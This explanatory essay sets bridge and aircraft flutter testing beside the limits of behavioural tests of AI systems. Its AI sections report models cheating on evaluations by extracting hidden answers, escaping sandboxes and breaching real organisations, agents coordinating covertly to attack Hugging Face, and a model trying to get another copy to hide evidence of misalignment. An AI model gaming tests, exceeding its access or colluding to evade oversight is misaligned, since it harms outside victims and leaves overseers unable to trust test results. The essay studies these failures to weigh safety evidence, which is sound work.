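This result strongly supports the step from a slice of deck to a complete span, but it is much weaker evidence for the step from a model to a real bridge. Even a large wind-tunnel model has a Reynolds number far below the bridge's, so the test could not reveal an error that affects all small-scale models.

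Researchers have to measure real bridges to check that step. *Identification of flutter derivatives from full-scale ambient vibration measurements* (Nikitas, Macdonald and Jakobsen, 2011) estimated flutter derivatives from the movement of the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, England, over two winters. Earlier researchers had done the same for the Höga Kusten Bridge in Sweden and the Iroise Bridge in France. Those earlier results agreed reasonably well with wind-tunnel tests, but both bridges were so far from flutter that the trends were unclear.

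Clifton is more informative because it is light and its vertical and twisting frequencies are close together, at 0.293 and 0.356 cycles per second. Nikitas and colleagues found that in strong winds, but not in light ones, the deck's vertical motion showed a second peak at the twisting frequency. The air must therefore have been linking the two motions, as it does in classic wing flutter.

They estimated the critical wind speed with a formula for decks that behave roughly like flat plates:

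U = 2·f_θ·B·√[(m·r/(ρB³))·(1 − f_z²/f_θ²)]

Here f_z and f_θ are the vertical and twisting frequencies, m is the mass per metre, and r measures how far the mass lies from the deck's centre line. With a width of 9.46 metres, a mass of 5,370 kilograms per metre and r = 4 metres, the formula gives about 18 metres per second, or 40 mph. If the vertical frequency were half the twisting frequency, and the twisting frequency stayed the same, the result would be about 50 per cent higher.

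A more cautious version of the formula in the British design rules predicts flutter at 14 metres per second. The Clifton bridge has withstood an hourly average wind of 15.3 metres per second without flutter, so this version is too pessimistic for Clifton, though that is safer than being too optimistic. Nikitas and colleagues conclude that the bridge could flutter at speeds somewhat below those that modern designs have to withstand. Their work shows that engineers can measure a real bridge's approach to flutter, but it does not directly test the conversion from model to full size because they had no wind-tunnel model of the bridge.

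The general record is also encouraging. Scanlan wrote that many bridges had moved in the wind since 1940 but that he knew of no catastrophe comparable to the Tacoma Narrows collapse. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because most bridges have probably never experienced winds as strong as those they were designed to withstand.

### The replacement at Tacoma and the Golden Gate's bracing

Washington State had a replacement design by October 1941, with a deep open truss much like the one Eldridge had first proposed. Farquharson tested it with section models and a 1:50 model of the whole bridge. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* notes that from 1942 to 1954, an advisory board of leading engineers also studied how to protect suspension bridges from the wind.

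Farquharson could not yet calculate a critical speed from flutter derivatives, so he and the designers tested a model of the proposed bridge, changed it and tested it again. According to WSDOT, they blew wind at the model from as much as 45 degrees above and below the deck, whereas designers today usually test within about 5 degrees. After they added open steel grates to the roadway, the model barely twisted.

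The bridge opened in October 1950 with the same 2,800-foot main span as its predecessor. Its main changes affected different parts of the onset condition:

- **Airflow.** The open trusses and the grates between the traffic lanes let air pass through the deck, which weakens the large vortex that forms behind a solid girder and so changes A₂*.
- **Stiffness.** Trusses 33 feet deep, with bracing across both top and bottom, resist twisting and raise its frequency. The cables are also 60 feet apart, up from 39.
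- **Damping.** Hydraulic shock absorbers at mid-span, at the towers and between the spans take energy out of any motion.

WSDOT describes the new bridge as 58 times more rigid than the old one, without specifying whether this refers to bending or twisting. (One of its tables also gives the ratio of truss depth to span as 1:112, but 33 feet in 2,800 is 1:85.)

The state's engineers expected the bridge to be safe in a three-second gust of 127 mph, close to the 120 mph that the old design allowed for. This is weak evidence that the bridge would resist flutter, because a three-second gust ends before the old deck could complete one full twist. The tunnel tests are better grounds for confidence. Cascade PBS's *How Washington’s most infamous bridge failure helped engineers prevent more* (2019) reports that the bridge came through 75 mph winds in 1951 without trouble.

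Engineers also used these methods to judge existing bridges. In about 1955, the Golden Gate's owners added a horizontal truss along the bottom of the deck. Until then, the side trusses had been joined only at the top, forming an open channel that twisted easily, like a shoebox without its lid. The new truss closed the channel into a much stiffer tube. In the early 1990s, Scanlan and a colleague found from models and calculations that adding fairings (shaped edges that guide the air) to the deck and railings could raise the bridge's critical speed substantially further.

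### How aircraft engineers do it

Aircraft engineers have an advantage over bridge engineers because they can choose the wind speed. They can fly a new aircraft a little faster each time and watch how its vibrations change.

The first American flutter rule, from 1931, relied entirely on observation, requiring that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration" in flight. An aircraft could satisfy this rule and still flutter at a slightly higher speed. By the mid-1940s, regulators required a safety factor of 1.2 on airspeed, according to the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the agency's current guidance for airliners.

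Today a manufacturer must show that an airliner is free of flutter up to 15 per cent above its design dive speed, which is already well above normal cruising speed. At the top of that margin, the pressure of the oncoming air is about 32 per cent higher than at the dive speed.

1. **Analysis.** Engineers calculate the damping of each mode of vibration as the airspeed rises. In one accepted method, every important mode must be stable up to the dive speed without any help from the structure's own damping. Over the last 15 per cent, the engineers may count on structural damping of 1.5 per cent.
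2. **Ground test.** They support the complete aircraft softly, shake it and measure its natural frequencies, the shapes of its modes and their damping. If the results differ from the calculation, they correct the model.
3. **Wind-tunnel test.** Where they are less sure of the air forces, they test scale models. The models also let them study broken parts that would be too dangerous to try in flight.
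4. **Flight test.** Test crews fly the aircraft at increasing speeds, set it vibrating at each one and measure the damping. They look for a clear trend and take more measurements if they cannot find one.

The rule's text, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, requires flight tests of new designs up to a specified maximum dive speed. The aircraft must have enough damping throughout, with no large and rapid drop near the maximum. A single safe flight at that speed would not establish this, because damping might drop sharply at a slightly higher speed.

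For the final 15 per cent, above the dive speed, the manufacturer relies on a calculation that ground and flight tests have checked at lower speeds, so nobody has to fly that fast. If the measured damping follows the predicted curve up to the dive speed, engineers have good reason to trust the curve a little further.

The analysis also has to cover damaged aircraft, including those with any single break in an engine's structure that makes the propeller's axis less rigid, the condition behind the Electra's whirl flutter. Manufacturers must also consider combinations of failures unless they can show that these are extremely improbable, meaning they occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The required speed is lower for damaged aircraft than for intact ones.

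Even so, some aircraft have surprised their makers. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the Boeing 747-8F cargo aircraft describe a vibration that sustained itself after a disturbance without growing further. The FAA still classed it as an instability. Boeing proposed a control system that would move the outer ailerons (the hinged flaps near the wingtips) to reduce but not eliminate the vibration.

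### Surprises that remain

A bridge that is safe from flutter can still move in the wind. In May 2020 the Humen Bridge, a suspension bridge in southern China opened in 1997, began to move up and down in a mild wind, and the authorities closed it to traffic. Engineers attributed the motion to vortex shedding. Maintenance workers had changed the deck's shape by placing temporary water-filled barriers along its edges, so tests of the original shape no longer applied. Nikitas and colleagues had warned nine years earlier that even railings and vents can greatly alter how a deck behaves in the wind.

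Researchers also study how large the motion becomes once flutter begins, which flutter derivatives for small motions cannot predict. In *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Large-Amplitude Flutter in the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2025), researchers at Tongji University measured the forces on a section model of the old deck as it twisted by up to 35 degrees. They used these measurements in a computer simulation of the bridge, then compared the simulation with a 1:110 scale model of the whole structure.

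The researchers found that the air's contribution to damping depends on the size of the twist. In some winds, the damping is negative for small twists and positive for large ones, so the motion grows and then settles at a steady size. They call this "soft flutter". In their simulation, the steady twist was 20 degrees at 15 metres per second, 24 degrees at 18.6 and 32 degrees at 20.4. At 20.5 metres per second, or 46 mph, a hanger a quarter of the way along the main span broke, and then the hangers next to it broke too.

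The simulation may also help explain why the real deck stayed untwisted for so long. In a wind of 13.2 metres per second (30 mph), an initial twist of 2 degrees died away, but one of 3 degrees grew into steady flutter. This supports the idea that the deck needed a push, but the wind was stronger on the morning of the collapse, and at that speed a smaller push, or none, may have been enough.

The Tongji researchers argue that designers should stop treating the critical wind speed as an absolute limit, because a bridge can survive flutter that is too small to damage any of its parts. Strengthening a few vulnerable hangers, they add, may cost little. They report that their simulation agrees with their model tests and with historical data to within 10 per cent. But the simulation gives a twist of only 24 degrees at almost exactly the wind speed recorded on 7 November 1940, when observers reported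 35 to 45 degrees.

The wind may have been stronger out on the span than at the instrument, but the gap is still a reason for caution. The existing rule requires an engineer to predict only when flutter starts, while the proposed one would also require predicting how large it becomes and which part breaks first. An error in either of those added predictions could be fatal. The FAA was stricter with the 747-8F, counting a steady vibration as an instability even though it did not grow.

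### A macroscopic remedy

Engineers could again vouch for a bridge in an untried wind once they had identified the mechanism, measured its coefficients and found a rule for applying the measurements to a larger structure. Everything in the calculation is macroscopic, including the deck's width, mass, stiffness and damping and the air's density and speed. Viscosity, which causes the doubt about the Reynolds number, is also a bulk property that engineers can measure without considering molecules.

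Engineers also did not need a detailed account of the airflow to calculate when a deck would flutter. Scanlan and his student John Tomko published measured derivatives for bridge decks in 1971, nearly thirty years before Larsen explained how vortices drifting across the Tacoma deck could feed its twisting.

But they did need to know that the deck's motion creates the force. An engineer who thought of wind as a static load had no reason to let the model move. Engineers who know the mechanism can also judge when to rely on their measurements: the real deck must have the shape they tested, its motion must stay small, and air must separate from it as it does from the model. The Humen barriers changed the deck's shape, and Scanlan's doubt about the Reynolds number is about whether the air separates in the same way.

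## What behavioural tests of AI systems certify, and under what conditions

Test results for AI systems, like wind-tunnel results, hold only under certain conditions. The conditions are harder to list for AI systems because nobody has an equation for how such a system behaves.

The systems at issue are large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and which can answer questions, write programs and operate a computer. Developers call a model an agent when it works through a task on its own, choosing each step and using software tools. Developers judge models mainly by behavioural tests, which examine what a model does and not its internal workings. Testers give the model questions or tasks, often thousands, and score the results.

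### Claims that developers base on tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised to take stronger precautions, for example because a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares early policies that set such thresholds. The policies called for evaluators to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before release and after release. They also called for a halt if the company's precautions were too weak for the risk.

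An alignment assessment estimates whether a model tends to act as its developers intended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies heavily on an automated audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026).

A safety case combines such results into an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a developer who uses the same model for a different purpose may need a new argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) addresses development.

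Tests that find no harmful behaviour can at most put an upper limit on how often a model behaves harmfully. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it does nothing harmful in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no harmful behaviour, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the tests are independent and are a fair sample of the tasks the model will be given in use.

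A further weakness of capability tests is that, although a success proves that the model can do the task, a failure may only mean that it needed better instructions or tools.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. The table lists four conclusions from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), with assumptions that follow from how such tests work.

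| Danger | What testers examined | What Anthropic concluded | What the conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Performance on a set of evaluations, compared with Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model could help to make known weapons but not novel ones | Weaknesses seen in tests would also hold back a determined expert |
| Faster AI research | Research ability and the company's own pace of development | AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace | The company would notice a speed-up as it happened |
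| Cyberattacks | Performance on hacking tasks, and attempts to get round the safeguards | No sign of novel offensive capabilities | Attackers are no more resourceful than the testers |
| Misalignment | Conduct in simulated scenarios, among other evidence | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | The model acts in real use much as it does in tests |

The conclusion about weapons rests partly on comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had made a similar argument about misalignment. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated a very low risk, and it showed no new worrying traits. Such comparisons save a lot of testing, but any error in assessing the earlier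 model carries over to the later one. By 1 September Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

For AI research, the card cites outside testing consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) did some of that testing, with five tasks and ten business days of access to Opus 5.5. In its summary, METR says the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. The summary is compatible with the card, but someone reading only the card could easily mistake METR's work for a check on the threshold.

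The same threshold became contentious in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a single underlying model with two levels of safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic stated that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its research. The blogger thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28). In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the figure was 2 or more. METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model, so it does not settle the matter for Mythos 5.2, but nobody could confidently rule out a doubling from those figures.

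The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to declare that it had met the threshold after all, because its policy also counts acceleration it expects from future models. In a passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic also admits that it has previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. This admission contradicts the assumption in the second row of the table.

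The "low" rating for misalignment comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which is structured much like a safety case. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed) and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic bases the claim about misalignment on its alignment assessment, its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the way it trained the current models, so the argument is not purely behavioural.

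The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Behavioural tests can do little to support it, because testers usually design them for dangers they have already thought of. If a model has an unmodelled failure mode, this is the claim that would be false.

Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.2 by listing what had changed. According to thezvi, the new model's stronger covert capabilities somewhat weakened the claim about those capabilities, and Anthropic left the seventh claim unchanged. thezvi accepts the "low" rating for now but worries that a series of small updates could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible.

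An AI system can be used outside the conditions it was tested under in at least five ways. The model may be more capable than those the tests were built for, its tasks may be longer, it may have different tools or network access, it may interact with other agents, and it may be able to tell a test from real use.

### Capability

A capability test can stop working when models become good enough to exploit it. METR (2026) found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate falls to half.

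GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the cheating.

| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
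| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30%, so the model's 50% time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. Counting them as successes gives a rate of 70% and a longer horizon. Discarding them leaves three successes in six attempts, which puts the horizon at exactly 16 hours but bases the estimate on fewer attempts.

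METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. The two larger ones are also extrapolations, because no task in the set takes a person anywhere near 71 hours. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable as long as it continues smoothly, but Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

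### Length of task

Companies already use models for work longer than the tasks in METR's set. According to Anthropic, one early tester of Opus 5.5 took less than a day to finish a code migration that would have taken an engineering team weeks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that another tester left the model working unattended for more than 18 hours. That figure is clock time, whereas METR's horizon measures how long a person would need, so the two can't be compared directly. These examples come from Anthropic's launch material, and they show that the model can do such work but not how often it goes wrong.

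Longer use also brings out rarer behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour of acting outside its instructions. A thousand one-hour tests would produce one incident on average, but more than a third of the time they would produce none. A single 18-hour run would have about a 1.8% chance of an incident. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for about 192,000 hours in total, and the same rate would produce about 190 incidents.

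That calculation assumes a constant rate. If agents become more likely to break a rule after days of failed attempts, short tests will miss the problem no matter how many are run. Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to include longer tasks and impossible ones, but says the testing "still has limits".

### Tools and network access

Anthropic has investigated four incidents in which Claude models had unintended internet access during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In July 2026, when Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents, Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three real organisations.

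The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions. This is standard in such evaluations, because a safeguard that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack. But without those safeguards, the test's isolation is the main protection against real harm, and here it had failed.

Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the search, but there were only four, and a Claude model may overlook the same things as the models it is checking.

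According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the rating changed from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty increased after these incidents were disclosed. The earlier alignment tests had not led Anthropic to expect this behaviour.

Anthropic has since tested for it directly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could not be solved without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (about 56), a large improvement on a failure that Anthropic now knows about.

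### Many agents at once

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

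Tests of single agents say little about such an event. Suppose testers had established that each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. If 1,200 agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

so an attack by someone in the group is quite likely. But the expected number of attackers is only 1.2, and 700 would be practically impossible. To predict a number like that, a tester would have to measure how likely an agent is to join after reading messages from others, which requires several agents that can communicate.

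Whether this was an unmodelled failure mode depends on which part of the event you consider. For bridges, the criterion is that no change of inputs to the calculation could have predicted the failure. This is hard to apply to behavioural tests, which rarely involve an explicit calculation. The break-in itself looks like a known failure mode whose safeguards failed. Evaluators isolate agents because they know agents may go outside a task. METR also thought the break-in was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and it had reported similar cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

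The number of agents that joined is a better candidate for an unmodelled failure. An evaluation that treats every agent as isolated cannot represent one agent recruiting another. But the agents could recruit each other only because the isolation failed, and a tester who had considered that possibility could have observed a group of agents communicating in a safer setting. On balance, the event was mostly a failure of safeguards, made much larger by an interaction that the test left out.

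Anthropic's incidents are more clearly failures of safeguards. The evaluations were based on a false assumption that there was no internet access, much as the design of the Quebec Bridge was based on a wrong assumption about its weight.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The easiest sign to count is the model saying so in its answer or its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

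However, counting a model's remarks about being tested can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, yet Anthropic found that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. In June 2026 Anthropic again described a model's awareness of being tested, this time that of Mythos 5, as significant and not always stated.

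Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal states, using a method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The table shows how often this happened, alongside the results of the sandbox test.

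| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness affected a choice | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, sandbox escapes fell from 21% to 3.3%, while test awareness rose by one percentage point. This gives little support to the idea that newer models stay in the sandbox only because they recognise the test. The comparison is rough, because the escape and awareness rates come from different tests and a model might recognise one more easily than the other.

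How much test awareness distorts a result depends on how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, recognises a fraction a of them, and behaves perfectly in those it recognises. It then misbehaves in 1%/(1 − a) of the others. This is about 1.8% at 43% awareness, which would hardly change anyone's judgement, but 10% at 90% awareness.

So 43% is not alarming by itself if the tests the model recognises are much like the rest, but they may well differ. A dramatic, high-stakes scenario probably looks more artificial than an ordinary coding job, and the dramatic scenarios are the ones that bear on catastrophic harm.

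Awareness can also distort results in the other direction. A model that mistakes a real target for part of a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, which is one possible explanation for the four Anthropic incidents. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the audit's results for awareness.

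### What developers and official bodies say about the limits

Anthropic acknowledges this problem. According to Help Net Security, it reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testers and research on the models' internal workings. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report on the release, quotes the company as expecting the difficulty to grow as models become more capable and people use them in a wider range of conditions.

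The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of researchers, similarly warns that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. OpenAI caught this and told METR, which found it reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies, such as a systematic effort to gain power. That inference is fair when a model hides its behaviour badly, but it weakens as models get better at hiding it. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

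METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A behavioural test would give the same clean result for a well-behaved model and for one that had learned to hide its faults. METR concludes that traditional testing before release cannot distinguish between the two, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

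METR did not have that kind of access, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

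## Does the lesson of the bridge carry over to AI?

No prominent researcher seems to have published a detailed comparison of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and AI safety. The closest work in the research literature is *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which uses bridges in general to explain safety factors. In its example, a designer simulates a bridge under many conditions and requires the computed force on every part of every steel beam to stay below a threshold. The paper mentions that some winds can set a deck oscillating, and predicts "even more intractable feedback loops" in an advanced AI system, especially one that learns by interacting with people. Its remedy is a safety culture around the designer. Tacoma is a difficult case for that advice, because the respected consultant, state reviewers and federal agency that handled the design never asked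 whether the deck could flutter.

You On AI Field Guide's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, an online guide, directly compares the bridge with AI, but it blames resonance for the collapse and claims that every catastrophic engineering failure involved something missing from the codes of the time, which is not true of the Quebec Bridge. Petroski was concerned with the use of AI in engineering design. Schrock's newspaper column *Why some bridges collapse* quotes his warning that computer design aids modelled on past successes can have only limited use. Other writers draw on different disasters. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* matches thirteen possible dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with historical cases, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) looks for organisational failings that AI developers may repeat.

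The following argument is therefore a reconstruction. A "regime" in it means a range of conditions, such as wind speeds or lengths of task.

1. A test or theory gives assurance only against the failure modes it can represent.
2. A change of regime can make a negligible effect dominant.
3. People will use AI systems outside the regime in which developers tested them.
4. Nobody yet has a similarity rule that carries AI test results across that gap.

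Therefore, behavioural tests alone do not support claims that an AI system is safe in the new regime.

An AI system may still be safe in conditions its tests didn't cover. The designers of the Golden Gate Bridge did not check it for flutter either, and it is still standing. But good test results would be a poor reason to believe the system is safe in those conditions.

Tacoma Narrows shows that a product can meet every accepted requirement of a competent profession and still be unsafe, as do the Comet and the Millennium Bridge. Any one of these cases is enough to refute the claim that meeting such requirements guarantees safety. But a steel deck and a language model have almost nothing in common, so Tacoma cannot show how likely an AI system is to fail. Whether meeting accepted requirements makes an AI system safe has to be judged from evidence about AI.

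### What a test can bring out

Behavioural tests have an advantage over Moisseiff's calculations because they run a real system, which may do something nobody thought of. A calculation includes only the forces an engineer puts into it. Farquharson saw his model twist even though the design method had no equation for twisting. AI developers are in a better position still, because they can test thousands of times the exact system they intend to release, while engineers can't produce a 120 mph wind to test a finished bridge.

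Even so, a test can reveal only the failures that its conditions produce and its scoring detects. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions during validation could partly reflect diagnoses that doctors had already made. Using ten times as many patient records would have made the misleading result more precise without correcting it.

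Narayanan and Kapoor also mention Sydney, an early Bing chatbot that went badly wrong in long conversations. Its developers evidently had not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. These examples are somewhat persuasive because Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about AI safety.

Using several safeguards helps only if they miss different failures. At Tacoma, the engineers aimed all their remedies at the vertical waves. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and do so independently, all three will miss the same failure only once in 1,000 times. If they share a single weakness, they will all miss the same 1 in 10. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques on seven failure modes to find out how much their failures overlap. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly criticises the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, which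 treats failures as random, like holes in slices of cheese that only occasionally line up.

### How often a new regime brings a new failure

Many designs that go well beyond their predecessors succeed, as the George Washington Bridge did. These successes don't refute the claim that a negligible effect can become dominant, because one example is enough to prove it. But anyone deciding whether to release an AI system would also want to know how often this happens.

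Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate such a probability for AI. They argue that there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, there is little basis for confident predictions of disaster or for confidence drawn from all the bridges that stood.

Tests may give no hint of how a system will behave outside the tested range. In winds below about 24 mph, the air damped the Tacoma deck's twisting, so an engineer who tested only at those speeds would have concluded that wind made the deck steadier.

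*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a comparable surprise in nuclear weapons design. In 1954 American physicists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It contained two forms of lithium, and they believed that one of them, lithium-7, would be inert. The lithium-7 reacted, raising the yield to 15 megatons.

Nielsen adds a case in which theory worked. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it would not. No safe experiment could have settled the question, so the example shows that people can sometimes establish that an event is safe without testing it, provided they understand the mechanism well enough to calculate the outcome.

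### Whether failures will appear while they are small

Developers can move into new operating conditions gradually, as test crews do when they fly an aircraft slightly faster each time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen with AI, because a system would have to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

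Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of trials. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think attention to safety helped companies succeed in the market, though with so few companies it is hard to rule out other explanations.

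The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Tests revealed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and later Claude models left their sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. But Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI's risks arise far more from deployment than from development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer had decided to rely on them.

A gradual release also works only if people watch the right quantity. By Starossek and Starossek's measurements, twisting of the Tacoma deck would die away at 26 mph but grow at 30 mph. Someone watching only for twisting would see none at 26 mph and might reasonably think the deck safe, whereas an engineer who set the deck twisting and measured how quickly the motion died away (its damping) would see the margin shrinking. AI developers can count rule-breaking and near misses, but nobody has shown that they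 can use any such count to detect an approaching threshold, as engineers can with damping.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth argues that AI safety researchers should concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, because humanity probably survives anyway if developers can see and correct the problems. This is a good reason to study such cases, but it does not make them more likely.

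### The case that nobody can rehearse the decisive regime

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that gradual release must eventually run out of safe steps. In his view, any plan for surviving artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to come from experiments on weaker systems, because if an experiment on a system that could kill everyone went wrong, nobody would be left to learn from it. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching how they handle ten.

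His main engineering example is Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft that stopped transmitting three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth could not have reproduced such long weightlessness.

Software updates can let engineers correct a mistake after launch, but Yudkowsky argues that this means of correction can itself fail, leaving the project as irretrievable as if updates had never been possible. His example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent it an update to protect its battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update.

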